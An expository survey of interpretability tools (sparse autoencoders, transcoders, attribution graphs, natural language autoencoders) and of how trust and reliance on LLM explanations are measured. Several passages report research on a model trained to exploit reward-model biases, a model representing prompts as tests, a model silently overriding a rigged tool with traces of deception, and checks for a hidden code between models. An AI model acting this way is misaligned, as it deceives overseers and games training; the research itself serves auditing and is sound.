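Researchers who build circuits from features instead of attention heads usually look for directions in activation space that each correspond to one concept, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". Linking these features from prompt to output explains the output in terms people can follow. It also adds a source of error, because somebody has to decide what each feature represents.

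### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes them partly to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so can't give each concept its own neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts: dogs, taxes and rain. It can give each concept a direction, with 120 degrees between them:

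$$v_{\text{dogs}}=(1,0),\quad v_{\text{taxes}}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad v_{\text{rain}}=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later layer can detect a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero. If a text is only about dogs, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only dogs register. If it is about dogs and taxes, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts register at half strength. This works well when few concepts occur together. That is usually the case, because most concepts are absent from most sentences. But the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits it.

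Larger networks have room for many more directions. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so it can hold at most 768 perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular and interfere only slightly with each other.

### Linear probes

Someone who already has a concept in mind can look for its direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To find out whether a model represents a patient's sex, for example, we could collect the activations $h$ for thousands of medical records and fit

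$$p(\text{female})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned. If the probe is accurate on new records, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the patient's sex.

This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose the rest of the network depends on $h$ only through another weighted sum, $u\cdot h$. Moving $h$ a distance $\varepsilon$ along $w$ changes that sum by $\varepsilon\,u\cdot w$. If the two directions are perpendicular, this change is zero, so the move would alter the probe's answer but not the drug the model recommends. The probe may also have learned something the model never computed. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out that earlier research on probing already distinguished what activations encode from what the probe learns and what the model uses.

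Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues contrast probing with reverse engineering, in which researchers first break the network into components and then try to determine what each one does.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known tool for this kind of decomposition. It is a small separate network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the vector from the list. The encoder computes the list, or sparse code, $f$, and the decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat h$:

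$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, usually of length one, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

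The three directions for dogs, taxes and rain sum to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild the dogs vector perfectly. The entries of the first code sum to 1 and those of the second sum to 4, so the penalty favours the first, which has only one active entry.

The penalty also makes the active entries too small. If a single entry should equal 1 and has value $a$, the loss is $(1-a)^2+\lambda a$, which is lowest at $a=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the entry comes out as 0.9. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) lists this shrinkage among the known faults of SAEs.

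Researchers call the dictionary's entries features, the same word they use for the properties that a network represents. But the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction and short codes, so researchers have to test afterwards whether an entry matches a concept that people would recognise or a step in the model's computation.

### Labels and what they miss

To label a feature, researchers collect texts that activate it strongly and describe what the texts have in common, or have a language model write the description. They can score the label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labeling as the slowest stage of the process and the one where reliability drops.

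Features are easy to mislabel from example texts alone. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which showed exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had mislabelled several. They had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was active on 36 + 59 but not on 32 + 23, although both sums end in 5. Few concepts outside arithmetic can be checked this completely.

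Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but often split one concept across several narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. A related fault is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one. A feature for American cities might stop responding to New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. The feature could then be inactive on a sentence about New York even though the model represented a city.

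Researchers test a feature's effect by switching it off, or by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. Many choose which features to test by how closely each one's activity tracks a behaviour across ordinary prompts. Guo and colleagues found that this is a poor guide to a feature's effect. In one example, which they selected after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that ranked first on such a score barely changed this probability, but switching off the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

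Suppose, for example, that two features always have the same activity on natural prompts, $x_1=x_2$. A model that outputs $x_1$ then behaves exactly like one that outputs $x_2$ on these prompts, so no amount of data from them can show which model we have. Yet switching off the first feature changes the output of only the first model. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any score that depends only on observed activations and outputs.

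Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of the cases where it had an effect. A probe was right in only 17 to 35%. The probe's rate is probably below 50% partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that was active only on earlier tokens. Researchers can therefore still use SAE features for interventions, but they should select them by estimated effect rather than by correlation.

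### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the contents of a vector but not how the network computed it. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input, so its features can stand in for the block's neurons. Lindsey and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of later blocks too. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, then

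$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The vector $a^\ell$ contains the feature activities, and $\hat y^\ell$ approximates the feed-forward block's output. The training loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, but here the penalty levels off as a feature's activity grows.

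The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Replacing the feed-forward blocks with these features gives what the researchers call a replacement model, which only approximates the original. The Haiku transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The researchers limited the test to somewhat difficult cases, which the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

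To explain one prompt, they add error nodes to the replacement model to supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation at the values that the original model computed. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the original's mechanism.

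With these values fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. If a source feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and its connection to a target $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold. Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to the "say Austin" feature, while "say a capital" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4. Each contributes 1.2, for a total of 2.4. An attribution graph uses these edges to connect the prompt's tokens to the output through the features. The graph can have millions of edges, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then group features with similar meanings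 by hand, partly to undo feature splitting.

### Tracing answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The graph showed features for "Dallas" activating features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating alongside this two-step route.

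The researchers tested this in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap is strong evidence that the state features influence the answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

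In a similar medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. In another case, a man had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and the model suggested chest pain. There, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared possible diagnoses to reach its answer.

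For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel routes. One combined "something near 36" and "something near 60" to estimate that the sum was "near 92". The other combined "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to work out that the sum "ends in 5". Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features.

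Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation differs from the traced account because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by being trained to predict the right token. An intervention supports the traced account of the last digit. When the model had to predict the year 1995 in a journal citation, it used the same "6 plus 9" feature. Replacing this with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. Checking whether the answer was right could not have revealed the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method, though this example doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

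These cases are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them insight they considered satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes.

### Where the graphs fail

Because attention weights are held fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why a head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues tried the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph linked the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but did not show how induction heads found that name. A graph for the Mary and John prompt would probably be just as unhelpful, since most of the heads in that circuit influence where other heads attend.

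Error nodes are another obstacle, because they have no label and no incoming edges. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features. If the model invents an answer because a "can't answer" feature stayed off, that cause will be missing from the graph unless the researchers already suspect it and add the feature.

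Tests of whether the replacement model's mechanism matches the original model's give mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The interventions in the case studies were also coarse, usually changing whole groups of features at once, at whichever layer gave the largest effect. They support a claim such as "the Texas features matter", but they don't confirm the size of every edge.

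### Are the features better than simpler tools?

The simplest alternative to a transcoder is to use the model's own neurons and ignore weak activity. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features scored better than these neurons on automatic measures of interpretability and, at a given level of sparsity, on reconstruction. They also acknowledge that other researchers have found SAEs to perform poorly at classifying text and steering models. A feature can be easier to label than a neuron but less useful than an ordinary probe to someone who already knows which concept to look for.

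*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an auditing test with even less favourable results. The target was a version of Haiku trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. For example, the target added chocolate to recipes because the reward model supposedly preferred them that way. An AI agent had to find out why the target behaved like this. Access to an SAE did not reliably help the agent. The SAE had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. An agent with only text search did well when its search was limited to the early training texts, which contained documents about those biases.

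The SAE in this test was trained only on generic text. In an earlier version of the task, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own data. This limits the criticism, but it also means that an SAE may miss a concept that was rare in its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues defend graphs as tools for discovery. They say a probe may be enough to test a hypothesis, but coming up with the right one is often the hardest part. They report that an experienced reader can spot key mechanisms in a successful graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours. This is a reasonable defence of graphs for prompts like the one about Dallas, where the shortcut and the two-step route would have been hard to separate by guessing. It doesn't help the case for the SAE in the audit, where the task was discovery. However, Anthropic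 hasn't abandoned SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary work on a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Putting activations into words

Agents in the audit did better with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced. An NLA replaces the SAE's code with English text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description $z$. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being explained. Training minimises

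$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big],\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect.

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text as their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries of the text before each activation, which gives a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8, and a penalty helps keep the text readable.

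An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the user's native language were Russian. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

In the audit, agents with an NLA identified the cause without access to any training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained traces of the documents about reward-model bias, and its descriptions could have drawn partly on those traces. A verbalizer trained on the unaltered model would be a cleaner test. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that this may be feasible, since NLAs lost little reconstruction accuracy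 when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation tends to make the model write, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they average the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at that layer:

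$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Without $J_\ell$, this would be the logit lens, which does not account for how later layers transform the vector.

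When Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of vectors that combine a few of these word directions. Anthropic explains that once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but did poorly on more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to a theory of conscious access in the brain, though they take no position on whether models have experiences.

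A word in the lens has a more definite meaning than a sentence from an NLA because it stands for an average effect on the output, though the effect on a particular prompt may differ. The basic lens covers only single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also doesn't show how the words are related, so "even" and "reward" could mean that the model will be rewarded for even numbers or for avoiding them.

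### Checking the wording

Accurate reconstruction shows that a description carries information about an activation, but not that its claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle. A wrong name from the right subject can still help the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those on a related subject did more harm than removing unrelated ones. The difference between true and false claims was too noisy to identify individual errors.

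The two models could also have developed a private code, in which the wording carried information that human readers would not notice. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

Anyone can check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself. Claims about its general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. There is no comparable way to check claims about what the model is computing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a recipe. The description is unlikely to reflect the model's computation,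 but nobody can rule out that it does, so the post calls it implausible instead of false.

Texts with known authors allow a partial test of whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal information that the prompt doesn't state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses properties such as a blogger's age group or an essayist's native language. It asks Qwen3-8B for the property in 32 different wordings, both with the text and with descriptions of four to eight of its activations. If the model answers correctly only from the descriptions, they have revealed something that it did not report when given the text.

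Researchers can test a claim about the model's internal state by changing the conditions and checking whether the descriptions change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with signs that Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. Such signs appeared in 4% of ordinary coding conversations and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs. The rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly the model represents a prompt as a test, since the researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign.

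Editing a description can test cause and effect. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the steering worked and the poem no longer ended in "rabbit". However, a vector built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

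A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. When "reward" was changed to "penalty" in the description, the resulting vector led to odd answers more often than a random vector did, although the edit didn't specify which number to write. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, but it supports only the claim that was edited, not the rest of the description.

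Some claims in a description can therefore be much better supported than others. In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this. The descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer. Because these references did not appear earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpreted them as a sign that the model had detected the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph does not settle whether this interpretation is right.

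## How trust and reliance are measured

An explanation can describe the network accurately and still lead people to trust wrong answers. Researchers test how explanations affect trust by showing people a model's answers, some right and some wrong, with or without explanations. They measure the effect with questionnaires or by recording which answers people accept, and the two methods can give different results. The result can also depend heavily on how many wrong answers the experimenter includes.

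### Questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Trust-In-LLMs Index, in which people rate six statements about large language models (LLMs) from 1 to 5. One statement is that the respondent tends to trust LLMs more than other people. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in the US, 521 of whom had used an LLM. Based on the users' ratings, they sorted the statements into two groups of three, which they call closeness (emotional trust) and reliance (trust in the model's competence).

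"Reliance" here is still an attitude, because the questionnaire doesn't record whether anyone acts on an answer. The two groups of items are also hard to distinguish. Early versions of the two groups correlated at 0.77 in half of the sample, which De Duro and colleagues took as support for keeping both because it was below 0.85. The final versions correlated at 0.94 in the other half. De Duro and colleagues point out that only reliance increased with cognitive flexibility, but that correlation was just 0.07.

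Some of the statements are questionable too. Agreeing with "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" raises the trust score, although someone who keeps the last word may rely on the model less. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded mainly to the first half of the sentence. Another statement is about spending time improving prompts, and people who have never used an LLM can hardly agree with it. Non-users averaged 7.4 points and users 14.6, but part of that gap reflects use rather than trust.

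The index's main limitation for research on explanations is that its questions are about LLMs in general. Two people with the same score could differ completely in which answers they accept, so the index can't measure what Lee and See call resolution. Experimenters can get closer to measuring resolution by asking for a trust rating after every answer and comparing the ratings of right and wrong answers.

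The trust people report may not match their behaviour. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes participants who said they verified LLM output completely but accepted the LLM's summaries uncritically. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people reported less trust in an LLM when the interface matched its claims with evidence from research papers, but their reliance did not change significantly. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small change.

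### Counting what people accept

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight measured how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's. This overstates reliance because it includes cases where people would have given the same answer without the advice. Eight measured how often people switched from their own first answer after seeing the advice. This excludes coincidental agreement, but it counts a switch from right to wrong the same as one from wrong to right.

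The most common measure, used in 16 of the experiments, was decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. It doesn't show how people reached those correct decisions. An example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how hard it is to infer accuracy from acceptance, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right two thirds of the time and people accept two thirds of its answers. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong answers, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

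It is therefore better to count acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Overreliance is then the share of wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right answers that they reject. Palod and colleagues also report what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This is the risk of accepting an answer, but it ignores right answers that the user rejects. If someone accepts only one answer and it is right, their false trust is zero even if they rejected ten other right answers.

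If people answer before they see the AI's advice, researchers can tell whether it persuaded them of a wrong answer or they had made the same mistake on their own. When people are wrong at first and the AI is right, the share of cases in which they switch to the right answer is called *relative AI reliance*. When they are right at first and the AI is wrong, the share in which they keep their answer is called *relative self-reliance*. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, we can't infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice.

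Measured overreliance can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose a person sees ten wrong answers from a model, had already made the same mistake on four of them, and switches to the wrong answer on two of the other six. Counting all ten gives an overreliance of 60%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases where the person initially disagreed with the model, which would give 33%. The second figure isolates the effect of the advice, but it is based on fewer decisions.

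### Sensitivity and bias

An explanation can make people accept more answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each answer gives a reader an impression of its credibility, and that the reader accepts every answer that seems more credible than a threshold. In this model, the impressions of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. Bias, $c$, describes where the threshold lies.

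If $H$ is the share of right answers that people accept and $F$ is the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.8)=0.84$. A $d'$ of zero means people accept right and wrong answers equally often. A negative $c$ means they lean towards accepting, and a positive $c$ means they lean towards rejecting. Lowering the threshold raises both $H$ and $F$ but leaves $d'$ unchanged.

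A good explanation should raise $d'$, but the best bias depends on how accurate the model is compared with the person. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people made decisions such as diagnosing skin cancer or spotting false headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. They therefore distinguished good advice from bad only weakly ($d'$ of about 0.43) and leaned strongly towards rejecting it ($c$ of about 0.63). The AI was right in roughly 62% of these disagreements and people's final choices were right in about 52%, so people would have done better to accept all of the advice, even though that would have reduced their $d'$ to zero.

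Estimates of $d'$ for one person can be very rough. Each participant in Palod and colleagues' experiment judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Anyone who accepted all four right answers would have $H=1$, for which $z$ is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to judgments of whether a teammate is human. With only four right answers to judge, the correction would turn 4/4 into 4.5/5, or 0.9, so it would largely determine the result.

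### How the model's error rate changes the result

Consider an invented experiment. Without an explanation, readers accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 80% and 70%. If the model is right with probability $p$, and readers are correct when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, their decision accuracy is

$$A=pH+(1-p)(1-F)$$

The table shows the results for a model that is right half the time and for one that is right 80% of the time.

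| Measure | Model right 50%, no explanation | Model right 50%, explanation | Model right 80%, no explanation | Model right 80%, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 55% | 75% | 58% | 78% |
| Decision accuracy | 55% | 55% | 58% | 70% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 45% | 47% | 17% | 18% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Bias, $c$ | −0.13 | −0.68 | −0.13 | −0.68 |

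The explanation seems useless with the first model. With the second, it raises accuracy by 12 percentage points because readers accept more answers from a model that is usually right. They distinguish right answers from wrong ones hardly any better than before, and $d'$ would not have risen at all if they had accepted 72% of the wrong answers instead of 70%. Readers who accepted every answer would be even more accurate, at 80%. If the model were right only 20% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy from 52% to 40%.

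Three experimenters could thus test the same explanation on the same readers and report no effect, a large benefit or serious harm, solely because they chose different error rates. The error rate also affects whether readers seem to rely too much on the model. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists one definition under which reliance is excessive when people accept answers more often than the model is right. By that definition, readers with an explanation rely too much on the first model, accepting 75% of its answers when 50% are right, but not on the second, accepting 78% when 80% are right. Under another definition, reliance is excessive when people accept wrong answers more often than right ones, and these readers never do so.

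Palod and colleagues made the model right half the time. They reasoned that with a nearly perfect model, readers who trust everything are rarely wrong, so every kind of explanation appears to work. An even split also simplifies the formula to $A=\tfrac12(1+H-F)$, so accuracy depends only on the gap between the two acceptance rates and doesn't change if both rise by the same amount. The design is good for testing whether an explanation helps people spot errors, but its accuracy figures don't show what would happen to users of a model that is right 95% of the time.

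If researchers report $H$ and $F$, anyone can calculate the accuracy for a different error rate, assuming people would still accept answers at the same rates. Those rates may change, especially if people notice the errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier work in which people judged a model to be less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy. The kind of errors an experimenter includes may therefore matter as well as the number.

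### Checking, answering first and payment

Readers who can work out the answer themselves have little need for an explanation. Palod and colleagues therefore used maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates, who knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve the problems. This isolates the effect of the explanation, but the results apply to people who have no other way to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a model. They independently varied whether the answer was right, came with an explanation and had clickable sources, and they recorded whether people clicked. This is closer to using a chatbot with web search, where people can look further if an answer seems doubtful.

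In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Researchers need this first answer to measure whether people change their answers, but most people who ask a chatbot a question haven't committed to one. Committing first may make people reluctant to switch, and Berger and colleagues found a strong tendency to stick with first judgments. These experiments may therefore underestimate how often ordinary users accept wrong answers.

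Payment matters because checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person will accept the AI's answer whenever

$$P_{\text{AI}}\ge P_{\text{H}}-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Here $P_{\text{AI}}$ and $P_{\text{H}}$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right, $\lambda$ is the cost of the person's effort, $\gamma$ is the reward for a right answer and $\beta$ is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one has no penalty, and a participant would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving a problem. If they would be right 85% of the time on their own, they should accept the answers of a model that is right 70% of the time, since 0.85 − 1/6 is about 0.68. If a right answer earned 60 pence, they should accept only if the model were right at least about 83% of the time.

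A flat fee makes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ zero, so participants have no financial reason to check anything. Flat fees are common. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers, 88 of which described how participants were paid. Only 47 of these mentioned both a basic fee and a bonus, and most of the others mentioned only a fee. Palod and colleagues used both, paying $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

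Bonuses can also distort behaviour. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify blurry images with AI advice under several payment schemes with the same maximum payout. A bonus for solving images without the AI reduced overreliance when it applied only to images where the AI had low confidence, but when it applied to every image, people gave up accuracy to earn it. Some of the overreliance in such experiments may therefore be a reasonable response to the pay rather than a sign of misplaced trust.

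### One session and long use

Most experiments last a single session, and trust can change afterwards. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students rated their trust in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. Right after first using it in a lecture, 49.3% trusted it more and 16.9% trusted it less. After extended use, trust rose for 39.4% and fell for 36.6%. By contrast, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. Neither result shows whether people got better at recognising wrong answers.

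Long use may also weaken people's ability to judge answers. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that longer studies have mostly measured whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they keep their ability to reason independently. Someone who stops practising a skill could go on making accurate decisions for months while the model is right, then fail to notice when it is wrong.

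Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. They counted the rest as acceptance, including users who looked the answer up elsewhere without saying so or who didn't believe it but moved on. A language model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it had labelled as checking or disputing. But nobody determined which of the answers users received were right, so these records can't be used to tell whether users questioned wrong answers more often than right ones.

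## How written explanations change trust and reliance

A written explanation can persuade readers simply because an answer seems more credible when it comes with reasons. It can also give them something to check, such as a figure or a link, or reveal a flaw that the answer alone would not show. Persuasion tends to make readers accept more answers, whether right or wrong, while checks and visible flaws should mainly make them accept fewer wrong ones. Most experiments measure a mixture of these effects, so their results depend heavily on what readers can check and whether they do.

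### Reasons that persuade

Kim and colleagues separated some of these effects in an experiment with 308 people, varying whether answers came with explanations and sources. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Half of the responses they saw from Theta, a fictional chatbot, were wrong. The researchers generated the explanations, including those for wrong answers, by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct.

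The table shows how often people agreed with Theta. The last column is the share of all their final answers that were right.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

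Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Readers already agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers when Theta gave no reasons, which left less room for an increase. The smaller increase therefore does not show that readers recognized many of the bad explanations as bad.

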